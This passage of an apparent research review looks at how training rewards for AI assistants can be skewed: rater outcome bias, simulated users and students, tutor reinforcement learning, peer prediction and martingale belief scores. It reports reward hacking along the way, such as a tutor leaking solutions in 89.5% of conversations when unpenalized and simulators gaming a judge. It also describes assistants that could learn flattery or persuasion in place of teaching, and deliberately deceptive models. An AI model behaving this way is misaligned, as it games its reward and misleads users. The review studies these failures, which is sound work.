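Raters who know the outcome may also misjudge the advice. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, point out that outcomes can be fair evidence of a decision's quality. If we don't know what a surgeon knew, a death on the operating table is some reason to suspect a poor decision. Outcome bias occurs when raters already know everything the decision-maker knew and still let the result change their verdict.

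In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the original experiments with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. He or his physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average when told that the operation had succeeded and 0.68 when told that it had failed. Even the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

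Outcome bias is less damaging to a training reward than it may seem, because it works much like luck and averages out over enough users. If 92% of patients survive and rate the decision 1.78, and ratings of the other cases average 0.68, the overall average is 1.69. The bias matters more when a developer draws conclusions from individual ratings. Rating scales also have a lowest score, so a ruined knee and a disappointing television can both get a 1 on a five-point scale. Patients who die can't submit ratings, so the data leaves them out.

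Hindsight bias is a separate error in which people who know the outcome overestimate how likely it was beforehand. If an assistant correctly tells a patient that a complication has an 8% risk, the patient may think it played down the risk if the complication occurs, or see the warning as scaremongering if nothing goes wrong. An assistant trained on these reactions could learn to avoid numbers and say that complications "can happen", which fits either outcome.

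Replacing human raters with a language model, as Liang and colleagues did, may not remove the problem. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Matsuura and colleagues in which models' judgements of clinical timelines shifted when the models were told the outcome, consistent with hindsight bias. A developer could reduce both biases by showing the rater a range of simulated outcomes, and how often each occurred, instead of a single outcome.

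### The option the user didn't choose

In most of Liang and colleagues' shopping tests, shoppers had only partial hindsight. They learned about the product they bought but not about the others, just as someone who has surgery never finds out how physiotherapy would have gone. One shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $950 and $770, but the RLHS assistant mentioned only the more expensive one. The shopper bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so with partial hindsight they had no reason to complain. Under the utility rule, the purchase scores 0.81 instead of 1.

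Liang and colleagues also tested oracle hindsight, in which shoppers see the full information about every option. In a shop, this only requires revealing the table, but for a patient, the world model would have to simulate physiotherapy that never happened. Seeing the other option's outcome can also mislead raters. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles, people judged a decision more favourably when the rejected option had turned out badly, although that outcome was also due to chance.

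With real users, a developer can compare groups instead. Comparing people who chose surgery with people who didn't would be misleading, since they differ in other ways. Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, avoided this problem with a website that tossed a coin for people undecided about, for example, leaving a job or a partner. On important decisions, 56% of those who answered two months later had made the choice that matched the toss, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. People whose toss came up in favour of a change in these decisions were happier after six months. The published version, Levitt (2021), adds that they were more satisfied with their decisions.

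A developer can get the same benefit by assigning users at random to one of two assistants and comparing their later ratings. Getting people to answer is harder. Levitt had 22,511 usable coin tosses but only 8,159 completed surveys at six months. If people whose decisions went badly are less likely to reply, the ratings will be too high, and perhaps more so for one assistant than for the other.

### Growing to like the choice

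People may also come to like an option because they chose it. In the classic experiment, participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's to fall. Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the choice might only reflect a slight preference that the first ratings had missed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for this, with 2,191 participants in total, and still found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. It is less clear how far this effect carries over to decisions as serious as surgery.

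If people adapted equally to every choice, all the ratings would rise by the same amount and a comparison between two assistants would still be fair. The comparison becomes unfair if people adapt more to poor choices, because that would hide the harm done by bad advice. It is also unfair if one assistant pushes undecided patients into a treatment while the other leaves them time to think, because only the first assistant's patients have made a choice they can come to like.

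The shopping experiments avoided this problem because the researchers fixed the requirement in advance. A 4K television doesn't meet a requirement for 8K, even if the buyer gets used to it. A developer could likewise record users' goals before the conversation and have raters compare the outcome with those goals. But, like concordance, this would penalize advice that changed a user's goal for good reasons.

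### A world model with opinions

Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but if a voter supports rent control, the world model has to generate what happens to the city afterwards. Suppose the model has a built-in assumption that rent caps reduce the supply of flats. Simulated voters who backed the cap will see the supply fall and give the assistant poor ratings, while those who opposed it will be relieved. Training will then teach the assistant to steer voters against rent control. With the opposite assumption, training would teach it to steer them towards rent control.

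Hiding the conversation from the world model doesn't help here, because the assistant can still gain by agreeing with the forecast, even though it can no longer gain by misleading the user about it. The danger is greatest when the assistant's own model serves as the world model, since its views on housing would then be used as simulated evidence that those views were right. Even with a perfect forecast, the rater would still have to answer the moral question.

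*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) offers some evidence that simulated consequences can match real ones. The researchers described a situation like Volkswagen's before its emissions scandal and asked a language model for advice, omitting names and dates to keep it from recognising the real case. Its first reply missed the risks of cheating on the emissions tests, but after a simulation of the consequences it warned of legal and reputational damage. This is a single case, though, and the model may have recognised such a famous scandal anyway. Hardly anyone disputes that the scandal ended badly, whereas a policy such as rent control has no agreed outcome to check a simulation against.

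### Asking real users later

Real consequences don't depend on a world model, but they take time to arrive. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, which comes much sooner. Suppose someone asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a paragraph and complains. The method calculates how likely each piece of the reply would have been if the model had already seen the complaint. Training discourages the pieces that become less likely and reinforces those that become more likely. The paper calls this hindsight, although the user has only read the reply and hasn't yet acted on any advice.

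*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% took part in a follow-up two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

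The researchers then asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. But the difference was just as large in the hobby group as in the group advised on a real problem. Overall, the two groups gave about the same answers and had similar well-being at follow-up. People who followed the advice may have answered higher because they were more motivated in general, or keener to please the researchers.

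Waiting did remove one distortion. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A reward based on how people felt immediately afterward would have penalized the assistant for discussing a painful subject.

Luettgau and colleagues measured these effects but didn't use the answers for training. Training on the answers might make an assistant better at getting people to follow its advice, whatever the advice was. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the model had flattered them more.

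## Simulated users as the source of the reward

An assistant trained on what its users understand needs a probe after every practice conversation, and people can't answer that many. The maths tutor described below had 10,000 training problems, with eight practice conversations for each. One pass through the problems would take 80,000 conversations. At 15 minutes each, that is 20,000 hours of students' time. Developers therefore have a language model play the user, just as some have one simulate the consequences of the user's decision. Researchers have trained tutors this way on problems with known answers. For contested questions, the evidence comes only from measurement, not training, and mainly compares simulated users' reactions with real people's.

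### Rewarding a tutor for a simulated student's success

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to help students without giving the answer away. Training repeats these steps:

1. A program picks a maths problem with a single numerical answer. The simulated student, another small language model, can solve it alone between 1% and 60% of the time.
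2. Either the student offers an attempt or the tutor opens the conversation, and they exchange at most 16 messages.
3. The student answers the problem several times, and a program compares each answer with the key.
4. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its help was suitable.
5. The tutor gets one reward for the whole conversation. Training compares the eight conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the better ones more likely.

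The reward is

reward = s − λ × (1 − p)

where s is the share of the student's final answers that are correct, p is 1 if the judge accepts the conversation on every count and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. Suppose a tutor's hints get the student to five right answers out of eight, while stating the solution gets all eight. If λ is 0.75, hinting earns 0.625 and telling earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If λ is 0, telling earns more.

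The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems, using a judge from a different model family to detect leaks:

| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
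| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a commercial tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave the solution away in nine out of ten conversations. With λ at 0.75, the student's success still rose more than twice as much as with the untrained tutor, and leaks fell by almost two thirds.

The student model can easily pass its final test without learning much. The test repeats the problem the student has just discussed with the tutor, and that conversation is still in its context, so passing may only show that it can finish a calculation the tutor nearly completed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would come later and use new problems. They also used only one student model and no real students.

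The answer key prevents the tutor from being rewarded for talking the student into a wrong answer, because the program compares the student's answer with the correct number. There would be no such check on an assistant discussing rent control with a simulated voter.

### A student built from real players' mistakes

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated students from the records of real people learning chess, English writing and mathematics. For chess, they first trained one model on 100,000 records from 100 players to capture mistakes that many players share. They then copied this model for each of 30 players and trained each copy on 1,000 of that player's records.

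Most of the training examples pair a position with the move the player made. The rest show a wrong move, a tutor's guidance and the move that the guidance points to. The researchers tested the simulators on positions they hadn't seen:

| Simulator | Chose the player's actual move | Corrected a mistake after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 51.5% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student | 23.2% | 71.9% |
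| Maia2, which predicts human moves but can't read guidance | 45.4% | 27.2% |

Only the first column compares the simulators with what real players did. For the second, a language model wrote the chess guidance afterwards, so the players never saw it, and the "right" reaction is a chess engine's best move. A simulator that took every hint would score 100%, although real players often misunderstand or ignore advice. The second score therefore measures how teachable the simulated student is, not whether it learns as a person would.

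Yang and colleagues then used the simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor saw a position and a player's mistake and wrote some guidance, the simulated student chose again, and the engine Stockfish measured how much better the new move was. For comparison, they trained a second tutor with GPT-5.4 as the student and left a third without reinforcement learning. Eight competitive players rated the results without knowing which tutor had written what:

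| Student used in training | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | Personalization (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim did best on all three measures, but the simulated student may not be the reason. The tutor's reward also included a score for following the intended teaching style and a penalty for misdescribing the board, and the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 had neither. These additions closely match two of the measures, personalization and accuracy, where the gains were largest. On the third, quality of guidance, the StudentSim tutor led by only 0.23 points. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra scores still come from the simulator, since they are computed from its internal state, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But a separate judge could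 have scored the same things for both tutors.

The tutor's reward also came from the shared model, so the experiment didn't test whether copying individual players helps. Expert raters judged the guidance, but nobody tested whether weaker players learned from it.

### How far the results hold for real people

Few researchers have tested AI tutors on what people learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) classified 88 studies of tutoring by language models, published up to August 2026. Fourteen used simulated students and 15 trained a model specifically to tutor. Ten measured learning in real people, and only one tested whether that learning lasted or transferred to new material. Many of the 88 weren't designed to measure learning, but of the 34 that reported some result for learners or their tasks, 24 didn't measure it.

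The results of the ten studies are mixed but fairly encouraging, and suggest that tutors can help if they structure their assistance well and students engage with it. In one five-month trial in high schools, students whose practice problems were ordered by reinforcement learning did better on an unassisted final exam than students who followed a fixed order. The trial is good evidence for training on the choice of exercises, but it didn't test training on what a tutor says.

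The most direct test of whether gains with a simulated user carry over to people used general assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users. One was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In both cases, the reward came from scores that two other language models gave each conversation.

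Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's average score in conversations with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when people worked on a piece of writing with this assistant and the untrained one side by side, they preferred the trained assistant's replies only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time. The study had 283 participants across all its comparisons.

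Language models also checked replies to a separate set of real requests against a list of requirements. On these checks, the realistic user's advantage was largest for creative writing and similar open-ended work, and wasn't clear for mathematics or coding. This suggests that an unrealistic simulated user is a greater risk when training on advice or contested topics, where more depends on how the user reacts. Using a larger model didn't significantly help for the role-playing user, but it did for the user trained on real messages. The checklist scores and people's preferences both concern the quality of the replies, however, and Suh and colleagues didn't test what users understood.

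### Why a language model makes a poor beginner

A simulated user has to start out ignorant, which is difficult for a model that was trained on most of what the assistant might explain. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for cases where the simulated learner shows knowledge it shouldn't have.

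Describing a weak student in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) divides real students into thirds by their results and compares them with simulated versions. These are the shares of correct answers on one set of exam questions:

| | Weakest third | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| Model told to play each student | 83% | 83% | 83% |
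| Model trained to predict each student's behaviour | 15% | 39% | 68% |

The role-playing model did equally well whichever student it was supposed to be. On another set of questions it got 50% right for every group, while real students got between 74% and 93%, so the model can also be too weak. In a tutoring conversation, one real learner expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4. All four of the simpler simulators expanded it correctly, so a tutor would have had no mistake to explain.

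Prior knowledge also limits how much a simulated user can gain. In *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) had a simulated learner study a set of questions and answers and then take textbook exams. They used its scores to choose training examples for a model that writes study questions. Without studying, the learner scored 61.2 out of 100 in sociology, and the best study questions raised this only to 64.9. In economics, the best questions raised its score from 0.3 to 58.2. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about rent control, so a simulated voter would probably gain as little as the learner did in sociology, and good and bad explanations would earn much the same reward.

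### Making a simulated reader less clever

Soós and colleagues tried to remove this excess knowledge from the simulated reader they used to choose science articles. Starting with a model that simply answered the questions, they made four additions:

- Personas: five types of reader, based on how real students had answered and sampled in the same proportions.
- Memory: the model writes a short note of what a reader would remember, then answers from the note without seeing the article.
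- An "I do not know" option.
- Stated probabilities: the model gives a probability for each possible answer, and a program draws one at random.

They measured the mismatch with real readers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

mismatch = Σ P(o) × log(P(o) / Q(o))

where o is one of three outcomes (right, wrong or "I do not know"), P(o) is how often people produced it, and Q(o) is how often simulated readers did. The mismatch is zero if the two sets of frequencies are the same. It becomes very large if simulated readers almost never give a response that people often give.

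| Version of the simulated reader | Overall mismatch | Mismatch question by question | Correlation with people's knowledge gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 4.953 | 5.099 | −0.063 |
| + personas | 4.897 | 4.975 | −0.044 |
| + memory | 4.613 | 4.183 | 0.065 |
| + "I do not know" | 0.381 | 3.653 | 0.272 |
| + stated probabilities | 0.023 | 1.934 | 0.263 |

Adding personas, the most common way to make simulated users more realistic, made almost no difference. The big improvement came from letting the simulated reader answer "I do not know". People gave that answer about a quarter of the time, but the first three versions of the simulated reader never did.

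The final overall mismatch was only 0.023, meaning that the simulated readers gave each kind of response about as often as people did in total, though often to different questions. For a single question, the simulated rate of "I do not know" was off by 0.270 on average, slightly worse than the 0.254 for versions that never used the option. Soós and colleagues had also tuned the simulator to match people's answers, which partly explains the low overall mismatch. The correlation with how much people learned stayed weak, at about 0.26.

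When the researchers compared two article writers, the simulator correctly picked the one whose readers learned more. But it estimated the readers' normalized gains at 0.378 and 0.330, less than half of what people achieved, and it predicted the gains for individual topics poorly. A developer can tolerate such errors when filtering thousands of articles, because many of the errors average out. They matter more in reinforcement learning. The maths tutor, for example, learned from differences between eight conversations about the same problem, and nobody has shown that a simulated reader can rank explanations that finely.

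Another approach is to calculate what the user remembers instead of asking a language model to play the user. In Woo, Rao and colleagues' *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026), each simulated reader has a number for how well it knows a concept and others for how strongly it holds particular misconceptions. Reading changes these numbers, and a formula turns them into the probability that the reader answers correctly. This reader can't draw on a language model's knowledge, but the researchers set the formula's weights by hand rather than fitting them to human data.

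Such a reader would also be easy to exploit. The program treats shorter passages as clearer and counts phrases such as "rather than" and "instead of" as signs that the text is correcting a misconception, so an assistant trained on its scores could raise them by writing short passages full of these phrases. Woo and colleagues used the reader only to compare teaching methods.

### A user who is persuaded instead of taught

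Even a simulated user who starts out suitably ignorant may react to arguments differently from a person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters publicly mark replies that have changed their view. The researchers paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful one to the same post. They asked eight models to play the poster and say whether each reply had changed their view.

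All eight did little better than chance, with between 41% and 46% of their answers wrong. The way they went wrong depended on the model and even on the wording of the task, as these acceptance rates, worked out from the published error rates, show:

| Model and role | Replies that had changed the poster's view | Replies that hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, playing the poster | 84% | 75% |
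| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, predicting the poster's reaction | 24% | 17% |
| GLM-4.7, playing the poster | 38% | 27% |

An assistant trained with the first of these simulated users would be rewarded for almost any argument. Asking the same model to predict the poster's reaction made it hard to convince, but hardly better at identifying which replies had persuaded the poster. The human labels are imperfect because a poster may have changed their mind later in the discussion, and the models had no information about the posters beyond their posts. But these problems don't explain why changing the model's role made it so much harder to convince.

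The models also differed from people in what persuaded them. Replies that introduced new content were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models, which responded better to replies that stayed close to the original post. Arguments that combined appeals to expertise or authority with other appeals worked better on the models than on people. If these tendencies carried over to training, an assistant would learn to cite credentials and avoid raising considerations the user hadn't thought of, which are often the most useful part of an answer on a contested question.

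Without an answer key, persuasion and learning can look the same. Suppose an assistant tells a simulated voter only that most economists expect a rent cap to reduce the supply of flats. When asked why, the simulated voter writes that some owners will sell instead of letting. That explanation came from the voter model's training, not from anything the assistant said. The grader still gives the assistant full marks for the sound reasoning, even though many real voters who read the same sentence could not explain why supply would fall.

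If both models also lean against the rent cap, the simulated voter will probably fill gaps more readily in arguments against it. A thin case against the cap could then earn as much reward as a thorough case for it, and the assistant would have little reason to explain the assumptions both models share, even though real voters who don't share them need those explanations.

The grader can add to the problem. In the textbook experiment, only 23% of the economics questions had a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini graded the rest from its own knowledge, and it also played both the learner and the teacher. Some of the improvement in economics may therefore come from GPT-4o-mini agreeing with itself. Using another company's model as the user might help less than hoped, since Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

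### What to check against real people

A simulated user used to reward understanding must learn from an explanation as the real person would, not just sound like them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained simulated users to write messages that a judge couldn't distinguish from a particular person's. In chat conversations, human judges picked the simulated message as the real one 57% of the time. The researchers had to cap the reward because early versions learned to write messages the judge found more human than the real ones. Neither the training nor the human judging tested whether the simulated users learn from explanations as the real people would.

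Comparisons of behaviour are more demanding. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scores 76.0 and people score 92.7. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) also covers learning, comparing the errors that simulated and real students make and how their knowledge develops.

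For the voter, a developer could begin by putting the probe to real and simulated people before any conversation and comparing their answers question by question. This would reveal knowledge that the simulated voter shouldn't have. To separate teaching from persuasion, the developer could then randomly assign both kinds of voter to read a proper explanation or a confident verdict that cites experts but gives no reasons. The probe would ask them to apply the reasoning to a revised proposal. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

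| Text | Gain in simulated voters | Gain in real voters |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with reasons | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Confident verdict without reasons | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Training on these simulated voters would give the assistant almost no reason to explain anything. By the formula used earlier for hindsight ratings, the check would need only about 23 real voters per text to detect a difference of 0.25 if individual gains had a standard deviation of 0.3.

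Averages can hide a shared opinion, so the developer should recruit supporters and opponents of rent control and compare each group with simulated voters assigned its view. A simulator that matches opponents well and supporters badly would reward explanations that work only for opponents. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure called coverage, the share of real students who have at least one simulated student similar to them. Coverage was lower when the researchers had only three real examples of each type of student, and a developer is likely to have the fewest examples of people with unusual views or little education.

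A simulated user that passes these checks once may still become unreliable, because training changes what the assistant says. The assistant may learn to give replies that work only on the simulated user and that no real person saw during the checks. Testing the assistant with a simulator it didn't train with is an inexpensive way to detect this. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, such a test revealed the same weakness that testing with people later did. But a second simulator may favor the same replies as the first, so the developer also needs to recruit new people at intervals during training and test what they can explain without the assistant.

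## Scores based on agreement between answers and on how beliefs change

Even if a simulated user learned exactly as people do, the developer would still need a reference to grade answers against. Some scores work without one. Peer prediction gives an answer credit for how much it helps predict what other informed sources say, and martingale tests check for changes in belief that someone could have predicted. Researchers have used both to score language models, and have trained models on peer prediction and on a related consistency test. None of the studies below extended these methods to rewarding an assistant for its users' beliefs.

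### How peer prediction scores an answer

Economists devised peer prediction to get honest reports from people when nobody can check what they say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. It has three roles. The source gives the answer to be scored, the target gives another answer to the same question, and the expert, a separate language model, tries to predict the target's answer:

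1. The expert states how probable the target's answer is before seeing the source's.
2. The expert reads the source's answer and states the probability again.
3. The source earns the rise in the logarithm of that probability.
4. The models swap roles until each has been the source for every target, and each model's scores are averaged.

In symbols,

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

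Suppose the question is whether a rent cap will reduce the supply of flats, and the expert starts out thinking that the target is equally likely to say yes or no. Sources who have studied the evidence agree with one another 80% of the time, and the expert knows this. One source has privately concluded that the answer is yes. With natural logarithms, its options are worth:

| What the source says | Score if the target says yes | Score if the target says no | Average |
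|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, as it believes | +0.47 | −0.92 | +0.19 |
| Something too vague to help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No, against its belief | −0.92 | +0.47 | −0.64 |

The averages assume that the target answers honestly and so says yes 80% of the time. Honesty pays best, and vagueness earns nothing.

Qiu and colleagues prove this more generally. If all the other sources and the experts are honest, no source can gain on average by lying, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives anyone a higher score. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. A second theorem drops this assumption and shows that honesty is still approximately the best strategy if there are enough sources and experts, all drawn from the same population. Neither theorem covers sources that collude.

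"Honest" here means reporting what the source believes, so a sincere mistake counts as honest. Other patterns of reporting can score as well as honest reporting. If every source in the example swapped yes and no, an expert who expected the swap would predict their answers just as accurately.

### How the scores tracked accuracy

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. The questions had answer keys, which the researchers left out of the scoring and used only to check it. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters gave the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was the expert. The larger models tended to score higher. The link between a model's average score in a domain and its accuracy there depended on the subject:

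| Domains | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technology | 0.66 |
| All other domains | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The method therefore worked best in subjects where answer keys are easiest to write. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sources' starting beliefs differ more outside the sciences. The same would be true of people discussing rent control.

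For individual answers, the correlation with correctness was much weaker. In a test with smaller models, it was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with the largest expert. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are always low, but that can't explain a negative correlation.

The scores were still good enough to train on. The researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet this method worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model 50 times that size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source does more damage to the expert's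 prediction and is penalized more.

Only one of the four models that supplied answers for that training was told to deceive. In a separate test, when two or three of four models were told to deceive, the Mistral expert scored the deceptive models higher. A much smaller expert still scored the honest models higher when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

### When every source makes the same mistake

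Sources can mislead the expert without colluding. Suppose they have all read the same studies of strict rent caps and wrongly conclude that the milder cap on the ballot would reduce supply too. A source that repeats the mistake still helps the expert predict the others and earns 0.47 whenever the target agrees. A source that notices the difference and answers no loses 0.92. It might recover some of this by explaining why the others are wrong, since the expert could then anticipate their error. A short, correct answer without that explanation would recover nothing, and training on the score would push the assistant towards the mistake.

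Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one of its datasets, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. It also reports that more accurate models had more correlated errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Their errors on each item had an average correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme cases. Asking more models does little to remove errors that they share.

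Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of them. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models' answers, the figure is 2.1%.

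Choosing models from different families does little to reduce false agreement. In tests that read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those pairs they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, and their answers look like those of two models that are right. As developers train models to be more consistent,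 this check will miss a larger share of the errors the models have in common.

Agreement is still useful where errors are mostly independent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between models to choose among 12 candidate solutions to a problem. On one set of competition mathematics problems, this did as well as an answer key would have. Solutions to such problems can be wrong in many ways, whereas a yes-or-no question about rent control has only one wrong answer for the models to share.

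To score users by peer prediction, a developer could treat a voter's explanation as the source and have the expert use it to predict what housing researchers, tenants and landlords say. These people must not have used the same assistant as the voter, because if it gave a thousand voters the same paragraph to repeat, the expert could predict one voter's explanation from another's almost perfectly.

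### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

The martingale property concerns one person's beliefs over time. Someone who expects to be more convinced tomorrow should be more convinced already, because whatever justifies that expectation is evidence they have now. Formally,

expected later belief = present belief

Suppose a voter gives a 60% chance that a cap will reduce supply, and is about to read a new study. The voter thinks the study is equally likely to raise this estimate to 80% or lower it to 40%. The voter can't predict which way the belief will change, but the average of the two possible estimates is 60%, so the property holds.

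He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure of how language models reason. They fit a straight line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

and use the slope as the score:

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − average Δb)(bᵢ − average b) / Σ(bᵢ − average b)²

where bᵢ is the belief at the start of case i and Δbᵢ is how much it changes. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. If M is negative, beliefs tend to move towards the middle or towards some common point.

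The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from the ChangeMyView forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. M averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. An M of 0.103 means that when a starting belief was 10 points higher, it tended to move about one point further upward at each step of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference overall. Having two copies of a model debate each other reduced entrenchment.

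In forecasting, where the outcomes later became known, predictions were less accurate when the reasoning was more entrenched. At an M of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than giving every event a 50% chance. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper reviews, where the only answer key was the conference's own noisy decisions, or for opinions, which had no answer key. The researchers suggest using the score as a training objective but did not train on it.

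GPT-4o read the reasoning one step at a time and, as instructed, estimated how likely the claim seemed to it as an independent observer. M is calculated from these estimates, so it may partly measure how the reasoning affected GPT-4o. The effect of a text on its reader is, if anything, closer to what a developer would want to know about users. Other judge models and two human evaluators gave similar estimates, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88.

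### Scoring voters before and after a conversation

To apply the score to users, a developer needs a claim that is either true or false, because "rent control is a good idea" has no probability of the relevant kind. Suppose four voters state the chance that the cap on the ballot would reduce the number of flats to rent within five years, both before and after talking to an assistant. The figures are invented:

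| Belief before | After a flattering assistant | After mixed evidence | After an equal push for all | After one strong study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 30% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 65% | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 80% |
| **Average change (points)** | **0** | **0** | **+15** | **+15** |
| **M** | **0.35** | **0** | **0** | **−0.5** |

The score detects a flattering assistant, whose users only become surer of the view they started with. An average of the changes would miss this, because voters move in opposite directions and their changes cancel out. But M is zero for an assistant that pushes everyone 15 points towards the same conclusion, since the size of the push doesn't depend on where the voter began. The last column would also be the same if the assistant had invented the study, so a well-argued falsehood that convinces everyone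 gets the same score as a truth that does.

An assistant could also get an M of zero by refusing to discuss rent control. A developer could therefore use the score only as a check alongside some test of what voters had learned.

M would also depend on how people answer surveys. Someone who reports 90% on a whim will probably report less the next time, which makes the slope negative even if no beliefs change. If a quarter of the variation in first answers is such noise, M will be −0.25 without any real change. An assistant that hardened views by 0.2 would then score −0.10 and seem to be moderating them. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials with 240 people and found that reported beliefs often didn't move at all, perhaps because people round their answers or hardly touch the slider. If half the voters repeat their first answer, whatever it was, M will be half of what it is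 among the rest.

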